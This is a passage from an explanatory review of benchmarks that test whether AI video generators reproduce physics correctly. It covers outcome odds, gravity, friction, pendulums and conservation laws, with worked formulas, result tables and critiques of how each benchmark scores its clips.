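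The problem is worse when one outcome is more common. Suppose a drawing pin lands point up in 70 per cent of throws, and a generator scores 1 if its outcome matches the recording and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect simulator would show point up 70 per cent of the time, so its average score would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A generator that always showed point up would average 0.70, beating the perfect simulator despite never showing the rarer outcome.

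Pixel error has a similar fault. For the balanced pencil, a generator could show two half-transparent pencils, one falling each way. The error at each affected pixel would be a quarter of the error from a solid pencil in the wrong place. Since a solid pencil would be in the wrong place half the time, the half-transparent pair would have half the expected error, even though it is physically impossible.

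Filming each event twice only partly solves the problem. Two throws of the drawing pin have a 58 per cent chance of ending the same way, and the ceiling would then be set as if that outcome were the only possible one. Still, variation in how events turn out can't explain most of the low scores on Physics-IQ. The areas where motion happened overlapped by about two thirds between the two real takes, but by at most a fifth between the first generators' videos and the real footage. If the events had often turned out completely differently, the two real takes would have overlapped far less.

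### Comparing the odds

For events with uncertain outcomes, researchers can generate many videos from the same start and compare how often each outcome occurs with how often it should. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) do this in *PAWBench*. In 25 of its 50 scenarios, the true odds follow from symmetry or simple counting, as with a coin, a spinner with equal sectors or a blind draw of coloured balls. In the other 25, such as a bowling ball rolling towards pins, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but couldn't work out how likely each was.

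Each scenario has one starting picture and one instruction. Pu and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times on each of 11 generators and had an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, read the final outcome of every video. A scenario counted only if at least 20 of its 50 videos ended in a readable outcome from the list. For the scenarios with known odds, they then calculated the total variation distance

D = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

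where p(y) is the share of readable videos that ended in outcome y and q(y) is its true probability. If a generated coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, D is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, or 20 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. For the scenarios without known odds, the measure is the share of possible outcomes that appeared at least once.

| Generator | Distance from true odds | Scenarios counted | Possible outcomes shown | Scenarios counted |
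|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 48.7% | 92% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.3 | 64% | 63.4% | 92% |
| Wan 2.7 | 26.3 | 92% | 50.0% | 96% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| LTX-2.5 | 30.2 | 60% | 57.4% | 88% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
| Kling 3 | 34.9 | 92% | 52.8% | 88% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| LingBot-Video | 41.8 | 72% | 58.8% | 100% |
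| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

The average distance is 31.2, about the same as for a coin that lands heads 81 per cent of the time. LTX-2.3 showed the widest range of outcomes, but it produced enough readable videos in only 24 per cent of the scenarios with known odds.

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score zero, because 50 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 25 heads. Pu and colleagues simulated this effect and got an average distance of 8.3, with 99 per cent of the simulated averages below 9.22. The AI judge is a larger source of doubt. It agreed with a panel of seven people on 81.3 per cent of the 888 videos where both gave a clear answer. If the judge was wrong whenever they disagreed, and every mistake increased the distance, its errors could account for at most 18.7 of the 31.2 points. The remaining 12.5 would still be more than chance would produce, provided the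 error rate was similar across the whole benchmark.

PAWBench scores only the outcome. In one video from Veo 3.1 Fast, a spinner ends on blue after a visibly inconsistent spin, and the video still counts as blue. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the motion leading to the outcome was right, which Physics-IQ is designed to measure.

### Whether the odds follow the scene

Pu and colleagues also checked whether a generator changes the odds when the physical situation changes. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and a pencil that leans left should always fall left. In Wan 2.2's videos, the upright pencil fell left 16 times and right 33 times. The leaning pencil fell left 27 times and right 19 times, so about two fifths of the readable videos were wrong. The lean shifted the model's odds in the right direction, but by far too little. In other scenes, irrelevant changes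 had too much influence. One scene showed a ball dropping past a peg on a board, and several systems changed their odds substantially when the researchers added a sign suggesting an outcome, although a sign can't affect the ball.

The researchers then trained five versions of Wan 2.2 on different mixtures of left-falling and right-falling pencils, and none got both the leaning and the upright pencil right. With 80 per cent left-falling examples, the leaning pencil correctly fell left in all 50 videos, but the upright pencil also fell left in 48 of 49 readable videos. Training on more left-falling examples made the model show pencils falling left whether or not they started out leaning.

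When GPT-5.5, a language model, picked an outcome before each video and wrote it into the prompt, the distance from the true odds increased for all four generators tested. When the researchers themselves requested outcomes in the correct proportions, the distance fell to between 10.8 and 18.0, but the generators produced the requested outcome only 38 to 58 per cent of the time. This method also requires already knowing the odds, which a simulator is supposed to supply.

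### Why a planner needs the right frequencies

A planner is a program that compares possible actions by their predicted results. Suppose a robot can save 10 seconds by squeezing past a vase, but will need 100 seconds to clean up if it knocks the vase over. The short cut saves time on average only if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent. If the real chance is 20 per cent but the simulator shows an accident in 5 per cent of its runs, the planner will choose the short cut because it predicts an average clean-up time of 5 seconds, when the actual average is 20 seconds.

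As with the basketball shots that always went in, nobody could spot the mistake by checking the videos one at a time. The distance D reveals it, because the error in an expected outcome cannot exceed D times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For the robot, D is 0.15, which allows an error of up to 15 seconds, and the robot's error is exactly that large. If D were 0.205, the lowest average in PAWBench, the estimate could be wrong by more than 20 seconds, twice the time the short cut saves.

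## Do objects fall, slide and swing at the right rates?

Researchers can also track an object through a generated clip, frame by frame, and check its motion against a physical law. This direct measurement doesn't require a recording of the same event. But distance in the clip is measured in pixels and time in frames, not in the metres and seconds used in the laws of motion.

### Why a generated clip has no fixed scale or clock

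Suppose a ball drops from a height h and reaches the floor after n frames. If the clip runs at f frames a second, the fall takes n/f seconds, and the implied gravity is

g = 2h / (n/f)² = 2hf² / n²

A drop of 75 centimetres in 19 frames implies a gravitational acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared (m/s²) at 24 frames a second, about a quarter of the earth's 9.81. At 48 frames a second, the same clip gives 9.6, nearly the correct value, because doubling the assumed frame rate quadruples the inferred gravity. The assumed height matters less, but doubling it would still double the inferred gravity.

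The frame rate stored in a video file sets how fast the frames are shown, but not how much time passes between them in the scene. Training videos include slow motion and time-lapse, usually with nothing to mark them as such. In *The Pulse of Motion*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the real time between frames from the motion itself. They trained a network on real clips with known frame rates, and its estimates for 4,000 other real clips were off by 9 per cent on average. Then they ran 100 prompts that didn't mention speed through 17 generator configurations.

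In every configuration, the average estimated frame rate was higher than the file's, so the motion was generally too slow. Veo 3.1 Fast's clips play at 24 frames a second but looked as if they should play at about 36. Correcting for that would multiply any gravity measured in them by about 2.2. The correction also varied from clip to clip, with a standard deviation of 25 to 52 per cent of the average, depending on the generator. No single correction would therefore fix all the clips, although some of this variation comes from the network's own errors.

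A generator might also stretch an event to fit the length of the clip. *Motion Without State* (2026) describes a check for this that compares 3-second and 8-second clips. If a fall took up the same share of both, gravity would appear (8/3)² ≈ 7.1 times as strong in the shorter one.

### Falls as slow as on the moon

*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a single law. The researchers used the 3D graphics program Blender to make 75 scenes, each with a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground. They gave six generators the first picture of each scene and a prompt asking for a natural fall, and each generator made four videos per scene. Software then tracked the ball until it landed. Since the researchers had built the scenes, they knew the drop height and were uncertain only about how much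 time each frame represented.

At 24 frames a second, the average gravity in each generator's videos was between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s². Gravity is about 1.6 m/s² on the moon and 3.7 m/s² on Mars. These averages make some of the generators look more accurate than they usually are, because a few very fast falls can raise an average a lot. One fall from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 (Wan 14B) implied gravity of 60 m/s², but the model's median was 1.2 m/s².

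Clip length may explain part of this. Most clips lasted about two seconds, and a fall from height h that takes exactly two seconds implies a gravity of h/2, which has a median of about 1.1 m/s² for these heights. Five of the six generators had medians between 1.0 and 1.3 m/s², as expected if they tended to spread the fall over the whole clip. The researchers also tried one-second clips, but the ball sometimes stayed in the air or a second object appeared.

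Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether each generator was simply producing slow-motion video. They used 30 of the scenes to calculate how many times too long a generator's falls lasted on average, then sped up the other 45 scenes by that factor, which was between 2.1 and 2.8. Average gravity rose to between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but gravity in individual Veo 3 falls still ranged from 1.3 to 29 m/s². They conclude that the slow falls are not a frame-rate artifact.

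This rules out a constant clock error, but not one that varies from scene to scene. In a more generous version of the test, the researchers calculated a separate factor for each scene from two of its runs and applied it to the other two. Half of Veo 3's values then lay between 8.6 and 11.1 m/s². Veo 3 therefore produces roughly the same fall each time it gets the same scene, although its timing is inconsistent between scenes. Values for the smaller Cosmos model, with 2 billion parameters, still ranged from 3.2 to 128 m/s².

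Adding the drop height, the ball's size, the camera's position and the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) to the prompt didn't help much. Wan 5B improved slightly, from 1.8 to 2.1, but Veo 3 got worse, from 2.3 to 1.6.

### Two balls in one scene

To remove the clock from the problem, Thozhiyoor and colleagues dropped two identical balls from different heights in the same picture. Both balls share one scale and one frame rate, so both unknowns cancel when the formula for one ball is divided by the formula for the other:

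t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

The times can be in frames and the heights in pixels. The strength of gravity cancels too, so the relation also holds on the moon.

The researchers also measured how far the lower ball had fallen when it landed, and counted how many extra frames the upper ball needed to fall that far. Two balls released together should cover the same distance in the same time, so this lag should be zero. The table shows both tests. The adapter in the last two rows is a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

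| Model | Average gravity (m/s²) | Median gravity (m/s²) | Average lag (frames) | Range of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.71 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.22 | −14 to 16 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.77 | −35 to 23 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.22 | −35 to 30 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.03 | −36 to 30 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | −0.95 | −8 to 4 |
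| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.51 | 5.63 | 0.14 | −5 to 3 |

Veo 3's upper ball was on average almost 7 frames late, or 0.28 seconds at 24 frames a second. Changing the playback speed can't remove this lag, so it is much stronger evidence of a physical error than a low value for gravity. It doesn't necessarily mean that the two balls accelerated differently, because the lag would look the same if the upper ball started falling a few frames late.

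Thozhiyoor and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that larger models reproduce gravity less accurately. The median acceleration for Wan 14B is only 0.05 m/s² below that for Wan 5B, and in the two-ball test the larger model did better, with a smaller average lag and less than half the range.

The adapter had a much clearer effect. After about six hours of training on just 100 clips of single falling balls, it raised Wan 5B's average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². Learning to play everything faster could explain only part of the improvement. The increase in gravity corresponds to falls about 1.9 times as fast, which would shrink the range of the lags by the same factor, but the range shrank more than fivefold. The adapter therefore also improved the timing of the two balls relative to each other, although no training clip contained two balls. It also brought the model's predictions closer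 to 361 real recordings of falling objects. But gravity in the model's own videos still ranged from 1.2 to 16.6 m/s², which is far from reliable. The researchers take the adapter's success with so few examples as a sign that the model already had some of the necessary knowledge.

### Principia's eight paired tests

In *Principia*, the same team (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) then extended the two-ball idea to eight phenomena. Each relational test compares two objects in one scene so that the unknown scale and frame rate cancel. The team recorded about 750 videos of real experiments and discarded those with flaws such as an uneven release or a slipping cylinder, which left 401 scenes. Edited copies with new backgrounds and lighting brought the total to 529. The experiments had to be precise, because a small difference between two ramps could look like a violation of physics. For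 the rolling test, the team made a solid plastic cylinder and a hollow aluminium one that matched in mass, height and outer radius to within 5 per cent.

Six generators received the first picture of each scene, with the experimenter and the release equipment edited out, and a prompt describing the set-up. Software tracked the two objects in the result. For most of the phenomena, the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

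where a and b are two quantities that should be equal if the law holds. Suppose one ball starts twice as high as the other, so the ratio of heights is a = 2. If the upper ball lands after 12 frames and the lower one after 10, the squared ratio of times is b = (12/10)² = 1.44. The score is then 1 − 0.56/3.44, or about 0.84. With correct timing, the upper ball would have needed about 14 frames.

For projectiles and collisions, the benchmark checks only which of the two objects travels farther, and the score is the share of scenes where the order is correct. The next table lists the eight relations, the scores for real recordings, and the best and worst average scores among the generators.

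| Phenomenon | What should hold | Real recordings | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | height ratio equals squared ratio of fall times | 0.93 | 0.54 (Wan 14B) | 0.22 |
| Bouncing | both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 0.98 | 0.50 (Wan 14B) | 0.16 |
| Friction | light and heavy blocks slide down in the same time | 0.96 | 0.85 (Omni) | 0.08 |
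| Rolling | solid cylinder beats hollow one by a set ratio | 0.94 | 0.78 (Omni) | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | period grows with the square root of length | 0.90 | 0.55 (Omni) | 0.21 |
| Spring | stretch is proportional to mass | 0.88 | 0.38 (Veo 3.1) | 0.07 |
| Projectile | ball from the higher ramp lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.25 (Veo 3.1) | 0.00 |
| Momentum | harder-hit or lighter block moves farther | 1.00 | 0.07 (Cosmos 2.5 2B) | 0.00 |

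Wan 14B had the best overall score, 0.419, followed by Google's Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. The smaller Wan model and the two Cosmos 2.5 models scored between 0.15 and 0.21. Yet all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of general video quality.

### What Principia's scores include

A clip can get a fairly high S even when its timing is wrong. If both balls in the example landed in the same frame, b would be 1 and S would be 0.67, even though the difference in height would have had no effect on when they landed. Wan 5B's average of 0.22 on gravity is therefore hard to explain by bad timing alone.

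Much of the explanation is how the benchmark scores clips in which objects don't move as expected. Before scoring a clip, the software checks that the objects move in the expected direction in about nine tenths of the frames with noticeable motion. The main text of *Principia* describes this as filtering out the clips that fail, but according to its appendix, they stay in the average with a score of zero. A generator whose objects often don't fall at all can therefore score lower than one whose objects always fall at the wrong rate. In the published examples, Cosmos 2.5 2B left both balls hanging in the air, and Wan 5B added a third ball. These failures would ruin a simulation, but they don't show what rate of fall a model has learned.

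If the blocks in the momentum test moved random distances, the block that should go farther would do so about half the time, and the score would be near 0.5. Scores of 0 to 0.07 must come mostly from clips in which there is no usable collision or the blocks move equally far. The examples include balls that jump onto the blocks and blocks that move exactly the same distance.

Some relations in *Principia*'s table are also stated loosely. It gives the distance a struck block travels as proportional to both the ball's speed and its release height, but speed grows with the square root of height, so the distance can't be proportional to both. This doesn't affect the momentum score, which depends only on the order. The spring relation could matter more because it applies to a mass at rest, whereas the software measures the lowest point a block reaches after dropping from a compressed spring, which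 also depends on how far the spring was compressed. This mismatch may be one reason even real recordings score only 0.88.

Camera movement is another source of error, though mainly for projectiles. When the researchers added an artificial sideways pan of 10 per cent to the real recordings, the projectile score fell from 1.00 to 0.42, while the other scores barely changed. The prompts specify a fixed camera, but the generated videos don't always have one.

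Scores also vary widely between scenes. Veo 3.1's gravity score of 0.52 has a standard deviation of 0.38. If each phenomenon has about 75 scenes, the average is uncertain by roughly 0.04, so Veo 3.1 and Wan 14B are effectively tied on gravity, and the order of the top two overall is not reliable. The gap between the leading three and the rest is much too large to be due to chance.

Model size had uneven effects. Wan 14B scored twice as high overall as Wan 5B, with the largest gain on friction, from 0.31 to 0.71. The larger Cosmos 2.5 model, seven times the size of the smaller one, scored only 0.20 overall compared with 0.15, and did worse on bouncing. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that size alone won't solve the problem, though the larger model had the better overall score in both families. The two Wan models also differ in frame rate, with one generating 24 frames a second and the other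 16.

### Whether AI judges notice a broken relation

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested AI judges on videos already known to obey or break the relation. They used a conventional physics simulator to create pairs of objects that break it, such as a longer pendulum that swings faster than a shorter one, and mixed these with correct videos. The judges had to answer "pass" or "fail". Gemini 3 Flash was right 66 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen models were right 50 to 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing if the two answers are equally common.

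As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90 per cent on springs and 84 per cent on friction, but only 47 per cent on the rolling cylinders. It is easy to see which cylinder reaches the bottom first, but judging the video also requires knowing that the solid one should, and the prompt didn't include that. Some of Gemini's errors on this benchmark therefore come from gaps in its knowledge of mechanics, which more frames or sharper video wouldn't fix.

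*Principia* times one half-swing of a pendulum and doubles the result to get the period, so a pendulum that later speeds up or stalls can still pass. The pendulum test in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* uses the same relation between length and period but also measures how much the period varies from one swing to the next, which can reveal such irregularities.

### Measuring one constant at a time

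A generated world with the moon's gravity would get a perfect score on a relational test, but a robot that learned to catch balls there would close its hand too late on Earth. Engineers therefore also need absolute values, which require a scene with a known scale and clock.

For *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed such scenes with a calibrated camera. They put a checkerboard of known size in the background and kept each object at a fixed distance from the camera so that software could convert pixels into metres. Each set-up isolates one physical constant. For gravity, an object drops or flies off a ramp. For friction, a steel block slides down a ramp covered in wood, rubber, plastic or one of two grades of sandpaper. For viscosity, a steel ball sinks through glycerine, corn syrup or honey.

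The software fits a curve to the object's positions to find its acceleration a. On a ramp at angle θ, the friction coefficient is then μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ). A ball sinking through a thick liquid soon reaches a constant speed v, and the viscosity is

η = 2r²(ρₛ − ρ_f)g / 9v

where r is the ball's radius and ρₛ and ρ_f are the densities of the ball and the liquid. On the real recordings, the method gave 9.78 m/s² for falling objects and 13.8 pascal-seconds for honey, against an accepted value of 14.1. The measurements are therefore accurate enough for the errors in generated videos to stand out.

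The Cosmos models continue a video from several opening frames, while the other generators start from one picture. A single picture gives only the scale of the scene, whereas the opening frames of a fall also indicate how much time passes between frames. The table gives the results for a smaller set of simulated scenes, with the standard deviation after each average.

| Model | Starts from | Gravity in straight drops (m/s²) | Gravity in curved throws (m/s²) |
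|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1, autoregressive | opening frames | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | opening frames | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Cosmos 1, diffusion | opening frames | 7.5 ± 3.7 | 6.3 ± 1.6 |
| Cosmos 2 2B | opening frames | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 13.2 ± 4.3 |
| Cosmos 2 14B | opening frames | 4.2 ± 6.7 | 2.9 ± 3.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | one picture | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | one picture | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
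| Wan 2.2 5B | one picture | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | one picture | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |
| LTX-2 | one picture | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 2.4 |
| CogVideoX | one picture | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

Most generators that start from one picture again produce falls in slow motion, and CogVideoX's objects on average accelerate slightly upwards. The Cosmos results are stronger evidence against the claim that these models simulate the world, because the opening frames they were given already showed the correct rate. In Cosmos 2 2B's videos, gravity was three times as strong for a thrown object as for a dropped one. The same model averaged 8.9 m/s² for drops in real scenes, while Cosmos 2.5's average went from 10.5 in simulated scenes to 4.8 in real ones. Upadhyay and colleagues say the models do about equally well on both kinds of scene, but the results for these two models changed in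 opposite directions.

A model's average can also be close to 9.81 m/s² when its individual clips are very poor. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026), Cosmos 3 came closest to the correct gravity, with an average of 8.09 m/s², but the standard deviation was 11.94. Only 46 per cent of its videos met the benchmark's standard for fall duration, and 8 per cent showed an object falling without drifting sideways.

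Video generators seem to do better on friction in WorldBench, but the benchmark's formula makes slow motion look like higher friction. Suppose a block slides down a 30-degree ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.2. If the generated video runs at half speed, the measured acceleration is a quarter of the true one, and the formula gives a coefficient of 0.48. In videos from several generators, the measured coefficient for plastic was between 0.44 and 0.61, compared with 0.22 in the real recordings, which would fit slow motion.

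Upadhyay and colleagues therefore also compared materials with each other. For each pair, they calculated how often a random clip with one material gives a higher value than a random clip with the other. Most generators clearly separated rubber from plastic. For the three liquids, most comparisons were close to chance, even though real honey is more than ten times as viscous as glycerine. A generator that shows the ball sinking at a similar speed in both has probably learned what a ball in thick liquid usually looks like, but not how the liquid affects the ball's speed.

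Generated pendulums also swing too slowly. *GAUGE* (2026) compares them with a real pendulum that has a period of 1.06 seconds. The closest generated period was 1.83 seconds, from Wan 2.7. At the stated frame rate, a period that long implies about a third of the earth's gravity. One version of Cosmos 3 had a fitted period of 18 seconds because its pendulum hardly moved.

### Asking for a different gravity

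If a generator's only error is its time scale, objects should still fall faster or slower by the right amount when the prompt changes the gravity. Wan 2.2 5B failed this test in a matched set of clips from *PhysEditWorld* (2026). Its objects fell with close to zero acceleration whether the prompt asked for a quarter, three quarters or ten times the earth's gravity. After training on examples with different gravities, the model produced accelerations that increased with the requested gravity.

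*PhysResponse* (2026) tests ten models and finds that they barely respond to the gravity requested in the prompt. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for the reference videos. Measures of visual similarity would not have revealed this, because repeating the starting picture matched the reference videos better than any model's output did. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity error of the ten, but when the prompt asked for the moon's gravity, its motion matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the earth's.

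## Are momentum, energy and matter conserved?

Some physical laws hold whatever the strength of gravity. Two colliding balls have the same total momentum after the impact as before it. A dropped ball never bounces higher than its starting point unless something pushes it, because mechanical energy can turn into heat but can't increase on its own. Two drops of water that merge form one drop with their combined volume, and a third ball doesn't appear out of nowhere in a scene with two.

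Tests based on these conservation laws accept every correct outcome, which is especially useful for collisions. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the overlap measures from Physics-IQ to compare real recordings of the same kind of collision, in which someone pushed a ball at slightly different speeds. The average overlap in place and time was 0.021, where 1 is a perfect match. A reference-based test would therefore reject most of these real collisions, but a momentum check should pass them all.

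### One collision in numbers

Momentum is mass times velocity, and the energy of motion is half the mass times the velocity squared. Suppose a red ball rolls to the right at 10 pixels a frame and hits a stationary blue ball of equal mass. Because the masses are equal, conservation of momentum requires the two velocities after the impact to add up to 10, with motion to the left counting as negative. The sum of the squared velocities starts at 100 and may fall, because an impact produces heat and sound, but it cannot rise.

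| What the clip shows | Red after | Blue after | Sum of velocities | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stops, blue moves off | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The balls stick together | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Red keeps too much speed | 6 | 8 | 14 | 100 |
| Red bounces back, blue shoots off | −4 | 14 | 10 | 212 |
| Red passes through blue | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The first two outcomes are physically possible. The third conserves energy, but its total momentum increases. The fourth has the right momentum but ends with more than twice the energy it started with. The last obeys both conservation laws but is still impossible, so a test also has to check that the balls collide.

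As in *Principia*'s paired tests, the unknown scale and frame rate cancel. The masses are harder because a picture doesn't show them. If the red ball were twice as heavy as the blue one, the third outcome would be physically possible, because the momentum would be 2 × 10 = 20 before the impact and 2 × 6 + 8 = 20 after it, with some energy lost. If the blue ball were three times as heavy as the red one, the red ball could correctly bounce back at 5 while the blue one moved off at 5, but someone who assumed equal masses would conclude that all the momentum had vanished. Researchers therefore have to establish the masses in advance, by weighing real objects, taking the masses from a simulator or specifying them in the prompt.

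### Forty measured experiments

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao and colleagues, October 2026) specifies the masses in the prompt. The equal-mass collision is one of 40 experiments in nine categories: motion and collisions; rolling, friction and balance; pendulums; optics; liquids at rest and floating; freezing and melting; electricity and magnetism; sand and draining liquids; and surface tension and thick liquids. An image model made the opening picture for each experiment, and the researchers revised the picture and the prompt until the necessary quantities were visible. Eight generators each made four clips per experiment, 1,280 in all.

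Each clip gets two scores out of 100. An AI judge awards the visibility score C, which reflects whether the objects persist and the required event can be followed. Software then measures positions, angles, times or volumes in the clip and calculates the physics score P. The total is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P

but P counts only if C is at least 80. A clip that fails this visibility gate therefore scores less than 12. The physics averages in the table include clips that failed the gate.

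| Generator | Visibility C | Physics P | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 98.25 | 51.11 | 57.76 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 91.06 | 49.12 | 54.89 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 90.07 | 35.44 | 42.46 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 69.44 | 37.52 | 37.79 |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 75.91 | 33.11 | 35.66 |
| LingBot-Video | 77.66 | 25.84 | 32.25 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 75.16 | 28.25 | 31.97 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 50.00 | 17.81 | 18.81 |

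Even Seedance 2.5, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, gets only about half the available physics marks. Results also vary widely between experiments. The next table lists seven experiments relevant to conservation, with visibility and physics scores averaged over the eight generators.

| Experiment | What should happen | Mean C | Mean P | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating vessels | liquid settles at the same height in both arms of a tube | 100.00 | 95.86 | 99.01 (VBVR) |
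| Freezing water | height grows by about 9 per cent | 52.81 | 89.05 | 96.21 (MiniMax) |
| Bouncing ball | each bounce is lower than the last | 78.12 | 58.14 | 90.76 (Seedance) |
| Merging droplets | total volume stays the same | 77.50 | 32.06 | 62.00 (LingBot) |
| Melting ice | water level stays the same | 28.12 | 11.86 | 95.61 (Seedance) |
| Equal-mass collision | total momentum stays the same | 74.58 | 5.37 | 26.06 (MiniMax) |
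| Melting ice with a stone inside | water level falls | 22.97 | 0.00 | 15.00 (Seedance) |

All eight generators scored between 93 and 99 on the communicating vessels, but the best total for the collision was 26.06, including 15 points for visibility. Part of this gap arises because the vessels are marked far more leniently. Most of the benchmark's measures turn an error e into a score of 1 / (1 + |e|/a), where a is the error at which a clip loses half the marks. For the collision, e is the relative change in momentum and a is 0.10, so the third outcome in the worked example, with an error of 0.4, would get 20 out of 100. For the vessels, e is the difference in liquid level divided by the height of the picture, and a is 1.0. A clip would get a physics score of 95.86 if the two levels differed by about 9 per cent of the picture height, or 65 pixels in a picture 720 pixels high. The generators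 are therefore less accurate on this experiment than their scores suggest.

The collision results are poor even by a lenient standard. MiniMax's average physics score was 13, which would mean that momentum changed by about two thirds in each of its four clips if they all had the same error. A clip in which both balls stopped on contact would still get 9. The measure also misses some impossible collisions, because it covers momentum but not energy. The fourth and fifth outcomes in the worked example would get full marks for physics, unless the AI judge noticed that the red ball had passed through the blue one.

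The bouncing-ball experiment does check energy. If a ball falls from 100 pixels and rebounds to 64, it leaves the floor at 0.8 times the speed at which it landed, since height grows with the square of speed. If the ball loses the same fraction of its speed at every bounce, each flight should last 0.8 times as long as the one before. The software compares the ratio calculated from the heights with the ratio calculated from the times, and deducts marks if a bounce is higher than the last. Four generators scored above 80.

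### Droplets and melting ice

In the droplet experiment, a small visual error can hide a large physical one. Two drops with radii of 30 and 40 pixels should merge into one with a radius of 45, because 30³ + 40³ is about 45³. If the generator draws a radius of 50, the drop looks only slightly too big but contains 37 per cent too much water. The calculation assumes the drops are nearly spherical, and half the physics score depends on how round the merged drop is. LingBot-Video had the best total, 62.00. VBVR had a higher physics score, 67.62, but half its visibility marks were missing and its total was 37.07.

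A video of melting ice can test whether a generator changes the water level only when it should. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the level stays the same when it melts. If a stone is frozen into the floating ice, the level falls once the ice melts and the stone sinks. A 100-gram stone displaces 100 cubic centimetres of water while it floats with the ice, but only its own volume, about 40 cubic centimetres for ordinary rock, after it sinks.

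Seedance scored 95.61 for the plain ice and 15.00 for the ice with a stone. All four of its clips with the stone passed the visibility gate, but none earned any marks for a falling water level. A generator that removes the ice and leaves the waterline where it was would produce these results. The results of a third version, in which freshwater ice melts in saltwater and the level should rise, fit the same explanation. Cosmos 3 had the best physics score in that version, 50, which is what clips get if the ice disappears but the level doesn't rise.

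### When the event never happens

As with *Principia*, a low total score may mean only that the clip never showed the event. Only 56.9 per cent of clips for the ten lowest-scoring experiments passed the visibility gate, compared with 89.4 per cent for the 15 highest-scoring. In the ice-and-stone experiment, six of the eight generators averaged a visibility score of 25 or less, so their results provide very little evidence about buoyancy.

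Removing the gate would create the opposite problem, as the freezing experiment shows. Wan 2.2 had a physics score of 95.76 but a total of zero, because the AI judge gave all its clips a visibility score of zero. A still picture of unfrozen water would get a physics score of 95.9, because the expected change in height is small compared with the tolerance. The gate therefore probably kept clips in which nothing happened from getting nearly full marks.

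The separate physics scores don't fully show whether a law was broken either. If the software can't extract the quantity being measured, the clip usually gets zero for it. Seedance's score of 12.2 for the collision could come from four badly wrong collisions, or from one clip with a 10 per cent error and three that the software couldn't read. Gao and colleagues state that such a zero is not a measured violation, but it lowers the average just as much.

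The researchers checked the measurement software on 480 animations they had programmed to obey the relevant laws. With the gate switched off, the animations scored 97.53 on average. This rules out gross errors in the formulas and shows that correct motion can score highly. But the animations were clean two-dimensional drawings, easier to track than generated scenes, and since all were correct, the test couldn't show whether the software recognizes wrong physics.

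The comparison with human ratings does include clips with wrong physics. Annotators rated 320 generated clips, which were then compared in 917 pairs, each from the same experiment. The software agreed with a reference annotator on which clip was better, or that the two were tied, for 51.58 per cent of pairs. An AI judge that scored the physics directly agreed on 43.40 per cent, and other human ratings matched on 56.60 per cent. The software's measurements are therefore closer to human opinion than the AI judge's scores, but people agree with each other so little that their ratings are a weak standard.

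### Conserved quantities in real experiments

Tragoudaras and colleagues built their benchmark, Morpheus, to provide a standard that didn't depend on opinion. It uses about 130 recordings of nine kinds of experiment, including falling objects, pendulums, springs and 12 collisions between metal balls of equal or different mass. Generators continue each event from one or more opening frames, and software tracks the objects.

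For a single falling object, the unknown mass drops out if both sides of the energy formula are divided by it:

E/m = ½v² + gh

Here v is speed and h is height. This quantity should stay constant during the fall, and the less it varies, the higher the conservation score. A second score measures how closely the motion fits the governing equation. To calculate it, the researchers train a small neural network to follow the tracked path while penalizing the network for departing from the equation. If no path that obeys the equation comes close to the tracked one, the score is low.

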